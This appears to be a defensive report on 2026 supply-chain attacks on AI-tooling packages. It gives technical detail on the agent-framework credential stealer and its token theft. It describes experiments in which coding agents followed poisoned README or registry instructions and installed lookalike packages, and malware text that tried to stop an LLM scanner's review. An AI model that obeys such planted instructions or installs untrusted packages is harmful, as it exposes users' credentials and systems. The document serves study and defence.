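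This copy could survive a restart and take commands from its operators. Its modules for collecting credentials and for spreading were switched off. The credential-collecting code covered more than 100 environment variable names, including those that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The operators could still have taken these secrets by running shell commands on an infected machine, and Microsoft warns that they could have enabled the modules later.

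### What disabling install scripts leaves uncovered

The npm option `--ignore-scripts` and the default setting in npm 12 would each have stopped the Mastra attack, but not the attacks on AsyncAPI and MemOS.

| Packages | What started the malware | Effect of disabling install scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mastra (June) | Install hook of a dependency | Malware doesn't start |
| Fake MCP servers (May) | Installation, and each tool call | Prevents only the theft at installation |
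| AsyncAPI (July) | Import | None |
| `MemoryOS` (September) | Import, through the logging setup | None; the package is on PyPI |
| MemOS plugin for OpenClaw (September) | Start of the agent, and each memory recall | None |

Python's nearest equivalent, telling pip to refuse source distributions, would not have helped `MemoryOS` users either, because the trigger was in the library's own code, not its build step.

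The setting still delays the malware. A machine that downloads an AsyncAPI package but never imports it doesn't run the malware, and a user who installed the bad MemOS plugin but removed it before restarting OpenClaw would probably have avoided infection. On a build server the delay can be very short, since the tests that follow an installation usually import the package within minutes.

Microsoft thinks the attackers deliberately left install hooks out of the AsyncAPI packages, because some security tools look mainly at hooks. npm 12, released the same month, gave attackers a second reason to avoid them. Two attacks are too few to establish a trend on npm, but attackers lose little by avoiding hooks. The malware starts later and on fewer machines, but those are machines where somebody is using the package.

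## Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026: a credential stealer that ran whenever Python started

On November 17, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of `agent-framework` to PyPI. The package installs Microsoft Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source successor to Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. Like one of the LiteLLM releases in March, both versions contained a startup file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even for programs that never used the framework. The malware copied stored secrets and requested new identity tokens from Microsoft's and GitHub's services, so the attacker could have gained access to a cloud account even from a machine with no stored secrets.

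`agent-framework` is a meta-package, a package that contains almost no code and exists to install other packages. The framework's code is in `agent-framework-core`. According to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), the meta-package has about 192,000 downloads a month.

### Two uploads in 33 minutes

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | Attacker uploads 1.26.1 |
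| 20:57 | SafeDep's scanner flags it |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | Attacker uploads 1.26.2 |
| 21:12 | SafeDep's scanner flags it |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.2 |

The two quarantine times are StepSecurity's, which Cornelißen (2026) relays in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*. Other accounts give later times that don't really conflict with these. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end at roughly 21:20, and Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for Wiz, says both versions were gone by about 21:30. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that 1.26.2 was the newest version on PyPI at 21:13, which also fits. By StepSecurity's times, people could install 1.26.1 for 31 minutes and 1.26.2 for eight.

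The malware could start much later than that. *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), Microsoft's statement on the attack, warns that removing the malware from PyPI did not remove copies from container images, download caches and companies' internal mirrors. If a build server made a container image at 21:10, the stealer might first have run the next morning when somebody started the container.

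### Removing the first version did not stop the attacker

The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 about two minutes after PyPI quarantined 1.26.1. The new version had different file names and an extra way to steal tokens, so the attacker had probably prepared it in advance.

Quarantining a release prevents people from installing it, but doesn't disable the account or revoke the token that uploaded it. In March, PyPI had quarantined the whole LiteLLM project, including its clean versions. Doing the same here at 21:06 would have blocked all new installs of both 1.26.2 and the clean 1.26.0.

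The second version number may also have misled people. After the attack on Mastra, its maintainers published their fixes under higher version numbers. A developer who had just heard that `agent-framework` 1.26.1 was malicious could reasonably have taken 1.26.2 for Microsoft's fix.

The attacker may have kept access after the second quarantine too. On November 18, SafeDep found that PyPI listed two maintainers for the package, `microsoft` and `vibiret`, and that `vibiret` had joined PyPI on the day of the attack. `vibiret` could also publish to five related projects, but not to `agent-framework-core`. StepSecurity had separately reported a new maintainer account.

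PyPI doesn't show the public who uploaded a file, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft has released the upload log, but the joining date makes `vibiret` the likely uploader. If the account was the attacker's, a stolen publishing token like the one used against LiteLLM wouldn't have been enough, because a PyPI token can upload releases but can't add a maintainer. Only a project owner can do that, so the attacker would have had to take over an owner's account or trick an owner into adding `vibiret`.

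This access also weakened the usual advice to pin the package to 1.26.0. That version requires exactly 1.26.0 of the core package, but it also brings in four of the other projects that `vibiret` could publish to, and accepts any version of them below 2.0:

- `agent-framework-openai`
- `agent-framework-purview`
- `agent-framework-redis`
- `agent-framework-tools`

A developer who pinned `agent-framework` and installed it afresh would have received any malicious new release of those four, as in the hypothetical `date-tool` example earlier. SafeDep found no such release, and Taylor later confirmed that the framework's other Python packages were unaffected. Taylor advises users to pin either the meta-package to 1.26.0 or the exact sub-packages they need, but doesn't mention `vibiret`. If that account still has access, pinning the sub-packages is safer.

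### Evidence that the uploads bypassed Microsoft's release process

Read found no tag or release for 1.26.1 in the framework's GitHub repository, and no malicious code in its main branch. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source distribution, along with a core package with the same version number. Version 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still required core 1.26.0. SafeDep found that every release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 had included a source distribution.

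According to Cornelißen, Aikido also found signs that somebody had unpacked the genuine wheel, added to it by hand and repacked it. Any one of these signs could have an innocent cause, such as a release job that failed halfway, but together they point strongly to a direct upload. Taylor has since confirmed that somebody had uploaded both versions "without authorization" and that the malicious code was not in the repository.

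Leaving the core requirement unchanged also helped the attacker stay unnoticed. Users still received the genuine framework code, so their programs kept working.

The malicious versions had no provenance attestations, but this did not help users spot them because PyPI had none for the clean version 1.26.0 either. Users therefore could not make the kind of comparison against a signed record that had helped Microsoft recognise the Mastra attack.

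### Microsoft has not explained the cause

Taylor's November 25 statement does not explain how the attacker gained the right to publish. Microsoft had taken the framework's GitHub repository offline, and Taylor wrote that it would stay offline until the company was confident it was safe to restore. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), published on December 1, gave no reopening date.

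The technology news site The Register suggested that somebody had gained unauthorised access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) describes this as The Register's own reading, unconfirmed by anyone else. Such access would help explain why Microsoft closed a repository that contained no malicious code. But GitHub administrators can't add a maintainer on PyPI unless they also control an owner's PyPI account, so the theory doesn't fully explain how `vibiret` was added.

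Microsoft's repository for ONNX Runtime, a program for running AI models, was offline at the same time, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers had linked that to the malware. Read and SafeDep found no link between the malware and the May attack on `durabletask`, another Microsoft package on PyPI.

### How the two versions differed

In 1.26.1, the startup file contained a single line that imported `agent_framework_meta`, a small module in the meta-package. The attacker had added a few lines to that module to launch the stealer. In 1.26.2, the attacker restored the original module and put the stealer in a new file, with a new startup file to import it.

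| | 1.26.1 | 1.26.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup file | `agent_framework_meta.pth` | `af_runtime_diag.pth` |
| File containing the stealer | `agent_framework_meta/_telemetry.py` | `af_runtime_diag.py` |
| The package's original module | Altered | Clean |
| Most credential files it would copy | 60 | 80 |
| Services it asked for new tokens | Azure DevOps, Azure | Azure DevOps, Azure, GitHub Actions |

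An administrator who searched only for the first version's file names would have missed the second version's files. The attackers also chose names that would look harmless, since many programs send their developers "telemetry", or data about how the software is running.

In both versions, the stealer moved into a background process, so the user's command finished without a noticeable delay. It also set an environment variable that made any Python process it started skip the malware. The LiteLLM malware had no working safeguard of this kind, which is how McMahon noticed it.

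Python 3.15, released five weeks before the attack, would not have prevented it, because that version still runs old-style startup files like these.

### What the stealer copied

The stealer looked for environment variables with words such as `TOKEN`, `SECRET`, `KEY`, `AZURE` and `OPENAI` in their names. `KEY` alone would match the usual variable names for most model providers' keys, including `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. On Linux, the stealer also searched the variables of up to 300 other processes, so it could have taken a key that a developer had given only to another program on the same machine, if the operating system let it read that program's variables.

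The stealer also copied files that hold credentials for Azure, Git, Docker, npm, pip and Hugging Face. It searched `/app` and `/workspace`, two folders where containers often keep a project's code and settings. Version 1.26.2 also searched folders used by GitHub's build machines.

The stealer sent all this in one message to a fixed address on webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect test messages. Cornelißen reports that analysts found no backdoor and no way for the stealer to download more code. Unlike the Mastra and MemOS malware, it could not take commands, but the attacker could still use the stolen credentials from another computer.

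### How it could get tokens that nobody had stored

Many organisations have replaced stored cloud passwords with short-lived tokens that a service issues on request. The service decides whether to issue a token by checking which machine or build job the request came from. It generally can't identify which program on that machine made the request, so malware running there can request one too.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, this arrangement is called a managed identity. An administrator might allow a virtual machine to read a company's stored files. A program on the machine can then request a token from a local address that Azure provides and use it to open the files. The stealer requested tokens for 12 Azure services and other resources, including file storage, AI services and Key Vault, where companies keep secrets. It could get useful tokens only if the machine had a managed identity,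 and those tokens gave it only that identity's permissions. Cornelißen cites Wiz's warning that stolen Azure tokens can remain valid for up to 24 hours.

A build job can request tokens in a similar way. Here is how the theft could work on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service:

1. A company tells Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, to trust one of its GitHub workflows. The workflow can then install new versions of the company's agent on Azure without a stored password.
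2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives the job an address and a temporary secret for requesting identity tokens.
3. The job installs `agent-framework` 1.26.2 and then runs the project's tests. Python starts, and the startup file launches the stealer.
4. The stealer requests an identity token intended for Azure. GitHub issues one that correctly names the company's repository and workflow.
5. The stealer sends the token to the attacker, who can exchange it at Entra ID for the workflow's access to Azure, if it hasn't expired.

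This works only in workflows that have permission to request identity tokens. The TanStack attack in May abused the same kind of token to publish packages on npm, whereas the `agent-framework` stealer was designed to gain access to Azure.

Both versions also tried this on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, where a job can request an identity token using an access token that the service creates for that job. The request works only if the build step has that access token in its environment variables.

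The attacker can keep access after the clean-up because, according to Cornelißen, removing Entra ID's trust in a workflow does not cancel Azure tokens that Entra ID has already issued.

### What reached the attacker

The stealer may not have obtained everything its code tried to take. KBY Technologies cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which reports that JFrog found the Azure DevOps token request was malformed and would have failed. The note also says StepSecurity had not confirmed that any service issued a token to the stealer.

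JFrog's finding does not cover the requests to Azure's managed identities or GitHub Actions, which used different code paths. JFrog noted that on Azure DevOps the stealer would still have copied the job's access token from the environment variables of any build step that had it.

The best evidence of how much data got out comes from the address that received it. Read confirmed that the attacker was using webhook.site's free tier and that the address had captured at most 50 requests, though each request could contain dozens of working credentials.

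Fifty requests would probably mean fewer than 50 victims. The stealer sent a new request each time Python started, so one build job could send several, and researchers testing the malware may have sent some too. But requests that a company's firewall blocked never reached the address.

JFrog found the address returning rate-limit errors, according to the same research note. According to Read, a free address accepts at most 100 requests and can return this kind of error afterwards. If the address reached that limit after Wiz counted, the final number could be closer to 100 than 50. The errors might instead mean that too many requests had arrived at once. Either way, some victims' data probably never arrived, unless a later Python start sent it again.

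Download figures also suggest a modest scale. At its normal rate, the package would have been downloaded about 170 times in the 39 minutes when one of the malicious versions was available. As with Mastra and LiteLLM, this estimate is not a count of victims.

### Why uninstalling the package could run the malware again

Running `pip uninstall`, the normal way to remove a Python package, launches the stealer in an infected environment. Because pip is a Python program, Python reads the startup file and runs the stealer before pip can delete anything. JFrog warned about this, according to KBY Technologies. The Cloud Security Alliance's note recommends removing the package with a tool that doesn't execute startup files.

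Any Python command can start the malware, so StepSecurity advises against running one on a suspect system, even `pip show`, which only displays information about a package. Investigators can safely look for the two startup files with the operating system's own search tools, which don't start Python.

Python's `-S` switch would skip the startup file, but pip normally won't run with that switch. Deleting the startup file by hand keeps it from launching the stealer again but doesn't stop a copy that is already running. In 1.26.1, the altered module would also remain, and importing it would start the stealer.

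Taylor tells users to rebuild from a clean image rather than downgrade in place. Downgrading with pip would have run the stealer again, and it could have sent the attacker any credentials then on the machine, including new keys that a user had put there to replace the stolen ones.

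## Lookalike package names, and whether coding agents install them

In all five main incidents above, the attacker had to gain publishing rights to a genuine package. Publishing a lookalike doesn't require those rights, because anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, but getting someone to install it is harder. In the Mastra attack, the attacker used stolen publishing rights to get `easy-day-js` installed. Most lookalikes instead depend on a mistake by a person, a package manager or a coding agent.

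### Kinds of name confusion

Four kinds come up most often:

- A misspelling, such as `tdqm` for `tqdm`, a Python library that draws progress bars. Bagmar and Saraf found `tdqm` in more than 960 public requirements files, although this particular package appears to be harmless.
- An added word, such as `python3-dateutil` for `dateutil`.
- Imitation of a brand. `plutov-slack-client` borrowed the name of the messaging service Slack without copying any one package.
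- A public package that matches a private name (dependency confusion), such as a public `acme-billing` with the same name as an internal package at an invented company, Acme.

*Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) drew the 13 mechanisms mentioned earlier from attacks on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry RubyGems. Five researchers labelled the same samples until they almost always agreed, then divided up the rest.

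| Mechanism | Genuine name | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Added prefix or suffix | `dateutil` | `python3-dateutil` |
| Reordered parts | `python-nmap` | `nmap-python` |
| Changed separator | `active-support` | `activesupport` |
| Changed grammar | `serialize` | `serializes` |
| Dropped scope | `@cicada/render` | `cicada-render` |
| Word of similar meaning | `electron-native-notify` | `electron-native-notification` |
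| Familiar word of different meaning | `discord.js` | `discord.app` |
| Similar sound | `uglify-js` | `uglyfi.js` |
| Removed part | `urllib3` | `urllib` |
| Regional spelling | `colorama` | `colourama` |
| Similar-looking letters | `django` | `diango` |
| One-character slip | `express` | `experss` |
| Familiar brand or technology | None in particular | `plutov-slack-client` |

Private-name attacks are missing from the table because the two names are identical, and the package manager makes the mistake.

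Simple slips made up less than a fifth of the attacks. The first 11 mechanisms accounted for 82%, but 722 of the 1,232 attacks came from a single RubyGems campaign that changed separators. Neupane and colleagues say those mechanisms' share falls to 43% without that campaign, but their totals imply about 56%. The 43% may instead be the share of attacks outside those 11 mechanisms, which were mostly one-character slips.

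The software company Sonatype examined 4,309 malicious packages and found that only 9% relied on misspelled names, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. The other 91% had plausible names, such as names suggesting a plugin or helper for a well-known project.

### How attackers exploit private names

Suppose Acme keeps a package called `@acme/billing` on a private registry:

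1. The attacker learns the name, perhaps from a manifest that somebody published by accident.
2. The attacker publishes `@acme/billing` on public npm with a very high version number.
3. One of Acme's build servers asks for the newest version. If its registry combines private and public packages, the attacker's version can win because its number is higher.
4. A laptop that lacks the private-registry setting looks only on public npm, so it gets the attacker's package whatever its number.

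A scope should prevent this, since only its owner can publish under it. But a company that uses a scope only internally may never have claimed it on public npm.

Microsoft reported an attack of this kind in May 2026. Between 18:47 and 19:03 UTC on May 28, two npm accounts published 33 packages under scopes that matched companies' internal ones. Twenty-six had the version number 100.100.100, and the other seven had the more ordinary 3.5.22. A third account added 12 packages the next day. The packages from all three accounts sent the same secret value to the same server, so one operator very probably ran all three.

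The packages included `ssh-keys`, `employees` and two that seem to imitate internal AI-agent software, `ml-ai-agents-agent` and `ml-ai-agents-agent-system`. Their metadata listed made-up addresses for a company code repository, issue tracker and documentation site, so a developer who glanced at it would have thought the packages were internal.

An install hook downloaded a second program from the attacker's server. A setting named `RECON_ONLY` limited that program to collecting information about the machine, including its environment variables. The attacker could have replaced it on the server with a more harmful program for later victims.

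### Attacks and security tests

Security testers also publish packages under private names, because some companies pay for reports of this weakness. One of the accounts in Microsoft's case uploaded a package described as "BugBounty testing" in April 2024. The 2026 packages look much less like a test. A tester only has to show that a company's machine installed the package, so they have little reason to disguise the code or to keep it inactive, as these packages did, on build servers where security tools might detect it.

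The PyPI package `azure-ai-agentserver-githubcopilot`, from April 2026, is more likely to have been a test. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2831* (2026), the package sent a notice that it had been installed and no other data. The entry's category is "PROBABLY_PENTEST". A pentest, or penetration test, is an agreed attempt to break into a system.

The npm package `agent-framework-web` appeared the same month. OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026) records only that version 9.9.9 contained malicious code. The high version number suggests a private-name attack, but the entry doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it was a test.

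### Testing coding agents with poisoned instructions

In July 2026 Bagmar and Saraf published an experiment on whether coding agents install such packages. A coding agent combines a model with a harness, the program that lets the model read files and run commands. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations: three Claude models in Claude Code, two of those models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, and Cursor's agent on its automatic setting, which picks a model for each request.

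Each agent received a small Python project and a routine request to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module would import. The request didn't mention security. The project's code was ordinary, but its documentation or settings led to a bad package. Six of the 12 scenarios involved package names. The others involved untrusted registries, outdated versions with known vulnerabilities, a build file that changed pip's settings, and an error message that recommended a package.

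An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided the package or warned about it before running the install command, because a malicious package can run its code during installation.

Bagmar and Saraf used 40 lookalikes for the four main name scenarios and ran each one three times with every combination, for a total of 1,080 runs. The agents tried to install the lookalike in 91 runs, or about 8%. In 68 of those runs, the agent pointed out the problem afterwards. Cursor accounted for 46 of the 91.

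The agents tried to install plainly misspelled packages, such as `requsts`, in only two of 270 runs when the misspelling was in a README, and never when it was in a manifest. They tried to install packages with changed separators, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, in 53 of 270 runs. When the README gave an innocent-sounding reason for a misspelled package, they tried to install it in 36 of 270 runs.

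The table shows how many runs each combination caught in the scenarios where results differed most.

| Harness and model | Changed separator (of 30) | Misspelling with a pretext (of 30) | Private-name attack (of 10) | Local registry (of 10) | External registry (of 10) | Hidden registry (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
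| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the private-name scenario, the README included an instruction to add a second registry to get an internal package. That registry also offered version 99.0.0 of the popular testing tool `pytest`, which pip would install instead of the real one. Some agents avoided the fake version by accident because they had split the installation into separate commands to prevent version conflicts.

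In the last three columns, the packages came from an unknown registry that was on the same machine, at an outside web address, or named only inside the requirements file. Most agents used the registry without objection. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models' training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, but mostly shows extra registries in legitimate projects.

Every agent ignored the package recommended in the error message, and every agent noticed when two project files gave different names for the same package. No agent refused an outdated version with a known vulnerability in any of 270 runs. When a requirements file contained 377 misspelled names, results ranged from catching the problem in all ten runs to catching it in none.

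### Why the same model gave different results

Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 runs in a follow-up test of the identical project in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught the external registry in every Copilot CLI run and in no Claude Code run. These differences are too large to be chance, so the harness affects whether a model catches the registry.

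It is less clear which part of the harness matters. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause for approval before it runs a command and Copilot CLI's built-in security instructions. But switching harnesses changes many things at once, and they ran all the agents without a person to approve anything. To test either explanation, they would need to turn each feature on and off separately.

Besides checking the address, Opus sometimes downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that it searched for environment variables containing words such as `TOKEN`. The test package's code was not disguised. An attacker who disguised the code as thoroughly as the Mastra attacker did might have got past the same check.

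### How far the catch rates apply to real attacks

The 40 lookalikes did not exist on PyPI, so the agents' install commands failed. The catch rate could be lower in a real attack, because an agent that looked up the name before installing it would find the attacker's package. Some of the 68 late warnings may also have appeared only because the installation failed. Bagmar and Saraf saw this in a smaller test on Rust packages, where two of three models corrected a misspelling only after the build broke.

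The changed-separator result may overstate the danger, though. PyPI normally refuses a new name that differs from an existing one only in its hyphens, dots or underscores, so an attacker would struggle to register `azurecore` there.

Most of the registry scenarios used one example and ten runs per combination, so small differences between agents mean little. The results describe these products as they were in June 2026, and companies update them often. A smaller test on npm gave similar results. Opus caught a misspelling of `request` every time, while Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it.

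### Warnings and automatic checks

Bagmar and Saraf added security instructions to the request. With the three Codex models, a general reminder to be careful raised the catch rate for the hidden registry from 0% to 33%. Asking the agent to verify names and sources raised it to 87%, and a specific rule about registries raised it to 93%. The starting rate of 0% was probably low by chance, since the same models had caught 9 of 30 in the main experiment, but the stronger instructions still made a large difference.

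Those instructions did not help the models catch vulnerable versions, but an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's catches from two in ten to ten in ten. The models could evidently do this check, but they did not do it reliably unless specifically asked.

Sonnet installed a malicious test package in all ten runs. It identified the package every time the user then asked for a security review, but too late to prevent the installation.

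Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that inspects each `pip install` command before it runs. It compares the package's name with those of popular packages and checks its age, registry and known vulnerabilities. The program stopped ten of the 11 scenarios they tried it on, missing the error message that all the agents had caught, but they had designed it for those scenarios. It flagged only five of PyPI's 1,000 most downloaded packages. It doesn't cover other ways of installing packages, such as `uv sync`.

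### Names invented by language models

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and register them. This is commonly called slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers included at least one invented name. When Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions in 2024, an average of 5.2% of package mentions were invented for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the 2026 rates underestimates.

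Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 35.6% of the Python packages suggested by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters did not exist, compared with 12.6% for a version about five times larger. Rates also vary with the type of question. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), they were 0–10% on routine coding tasks and 40–73% on questions designed to provoke invented names.

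All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the names differed from a real package's name by one character. An attacker couldn't register some of them, because somebody already owned the npm scope or PyPI's rules blocked the name.

Attackers do not seem to be registering many of these names. Of the 2,282 names that the models in Churilov's study invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it.

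Invented names can also spread through written instructions. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* gives the example of `react-codeshift`, a blend of two real package names. The name first appeared in October 2025 in a set of model-written "skills", which are instruction files for coding agents, and people copied it into 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered it in January 2026 to keep attackers from taking it. The empty package then had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, though npm's download counts can't confirm that.

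There is stronger evidence that agents install such packages inside companies. Researchers at an Israeli startup examined `llms.txt` files, which companies publish to tell AI systems how to use their websites and products. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that files on 120 corporate sites pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (Ars Technica, 2026) counts 227 install commands with this problem. Some of the commands may have come from a model and others from outdated documentation.

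The researchers registered a few of the names with harmless packages that reported each installation. Within an hour, one was installed on a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and installations on a few dozen more machines followed. According to the reports, the programs that started the installations included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

Agents can make the same kind of mistake with code repositories. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models invented the owner for 92% of the recently popular GitHub projects they were asked to find by name. Coding assistants then downloaded code from some of the wrong addresses.

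### Whether agents are riskier than a hurried person

People also install the wrong packages. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 experiment, before coding agents existed, in which Tschacher recorded in two weeks 45,334 installations of packages with misspelled names. The better agents are probably more careful about plain misspellings than a developer in a hurry.

Agents may be no better than people at avoiding malicious packages when the registry is unfamiliar or official documentation names the package. A developer who trusts a README is likely to copy its install command too. Alon Hertz, one of the `llms.txt` researchers, said that neither agents nor the people supervising them question a vendor's documentation.

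The closest direct comparison between agents and people concerns vulnerable versions. Singla and colleagues, whom Bagmar and Saraf cite, examined 117,062 dependency changes and found that agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. This suggests agents are less careful about versions, but it doesn't measure how often either would install a lookalike package.

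The risk also depends on how many packages agents install. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom's figures don't show how many of these a person would have installed anyway. If an agent installs five times as many packages as a person would, its error rate per package has to be a fifth of the person's to keep the number of bad installations the same.

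Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group. A fair test would give the same projects to agents and to developers working against a deadline, publish lookalike packages on a test registry, and count how many each group installs per finished project.

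## How malicious releases are detected

Developers and coding agents can't check much in the seconds before an install, so security companies scan new releases as they appear on the registries. Their scanners flagged the Mastra lookalike after six minutes and the first malicious `agent-framework` release after 22 minutes. The LiteLLM malware was instead discovered because it crashed an engineer's computer.

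### Registry records

Before opening a package, a scanner can check the registry's records for when a release appeared, which packages it depends on, whether it has a provenance attestation and, on npm, which account uploaded it. The scanner looks for departures from the project's usual release process, such as a version with no matching tag on GitHub, or the manual upload that helped Microsoft recognise the Mastra attack.

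These checks work well against an attacker who has only a stolen token, but they do little against one who controls the project's build, because the malicious releases look routine and can carry valid attestations, as TanStack's did. They also do little against a new lookalike package, which has no earlier releases to compare against.

Some scanners also treat very new packages as suspicious, and the attacker who compromised Axios in March seems to have planned for that. According to TrendAI's *axios npm package compromised*, a clean version of the lookalike dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, appeared on npm 18 hours before the malicious one. StepSecurity says this was meant to avoid "brand-new package" alarms. Scanners still flagged the malicious version within six minutes, at 00:05 UTC on March 31. The first malicious Axios release came 16 minutes later, and npm didn't remove it until about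 03:30. As with Mastra, the early alarm could protect only the scanners' own users.

### Changes since the last release

When an attacker hijacks a well-known package, most of its code usually stays the same, so comparing it with the previous version can isolate what the attacker added. Joe Desimone, of the software company Elastic, built a monitor on this idea after the Trivy breach. It checks the registries for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages, compares each with the previous version, and uses a language model to check whether the changes look malicious. The monitor caught the Axios compromise soon afterwards.

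The comparison doesn't always show the malware itself. In the Axios attack, the only meaningful change Datadog found was an added dependency, which a scanner would also have had to fetch and examine. The method can't help with a package's first release. An attacker could also hide malicious code in a large update, since a few lines are often enough. In the malicious PyPI packages that Ryan and colleagues labelled, only 7.1% of the code was malicious.

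### Static analysis

Static analysis means examining code without running it. The simplest tools search for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a file. Others use taint analysis, which follows data through a program, for example from the line that reads a password to the line that sends it over the network. Machine-learning tools measure many features of a package, such as the number of encoded strings, and compare them with those of known malware.

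Ryan and colleagues sorted the suspicious code in their sample into 47 kinds. The three most common were code that hides errors (384 of 2,962 instances), shell commands (244) and encoded text (226). Code that collects information about the machine was also frequent (217). Harmless packages also do all of these things. An installer may run shell commands to compile a component, and a cloud library has to read a key and send it somewhere.

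Attackers can also disguise their code. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues rewrote malicious Python packages to look different but work the same way, choosing the changes that most lowered their detector's suspicion score. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless packages, the detector caught 95% of the original malware but 24% of the rewritten versions. Training it on rewritten examples raised its detection rate for rewritten malware to 87%, though the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training examples.

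Some malware, such as a dropper, leaves little in the package to find. According to *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026), Amazon found that North Korean attackers have split malware across several npm packages, with encrypted content in one and the code to decrypt it in another. A scanner that examines one package at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

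### Running the package in a sandbox

A scanner can install and import the package in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. Disguising the code does not hide these actions when it runs. StepSecurity's monitor does something similar in real builds. During the Axios attack, it flagged a connection in a build of Backstage, an open-source project, because no earlier build had made it.

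A sandbox records only what happens during the test, so a test that only installed and imported the MemOS plugin would have missed its malware. Malware can also stay inactive when it detects a test machine, or its server can withhold the real program. When JFrog first fetched the file that the malicious `guardrails-ai` release downloads, the server returned only a taunting message.

### Review by a language model

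A language model can analyze a release's full files, or only the changes from the previous version, and return a verdict on whether the release is malicious, with an explanation. It can often identify the purpose of obfuscated code, which is hard to do with fixed rules. But its accuracy depends heavily on what other information it is given.

Guo and colleagues tested two systems that both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard caught 94% of the malicious releases, while SocketAI, which they rebuilt from a published description, caught 44%. SocketAI gives the model only the code, then tells it to challenge its own findings. IntelGuard gives the model the code along with examples of similar malware from a collection built from more than 8,000 threat reports. The gap could be smaller on new malware, because IntelGuard's collection may include reports on some of the packages in the test.

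A language model that scans a package also reads any text the attacker has put in it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that included text meant to stop a language model from finishing its review. In JFrog's tests, some models gave no verdict, while others flagged both the text and the malware. A scanning system that counts a missing verdict as a pass would let such a package through. Cohen recommends sending the package to another kind of check, and notes that ordinary rules could have caught this version of the worm by its install hook and disguised code.

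According to Wes, it is unknown how often text in a malicious package has changed a real reviewer's verdict. Amazon warned in August that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

### How npm detectors compare

In March 2026 Guo and colleagues released a large comparison of npm detectors. They collected 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 packages, after three experts had reviewed the candidates and removed 1,367 as mislabelled. They used 7,288 of npm's most downloaded packages as harmless examples. They tested 11 tools in 16 variants, one of which ranks packages instead of giving a verdict. The table shows some of the others. Its false-alarm column is calculated from the published scores.

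| Detector | Method | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with known examples | 93.8% | 1.5% | 98.2% |
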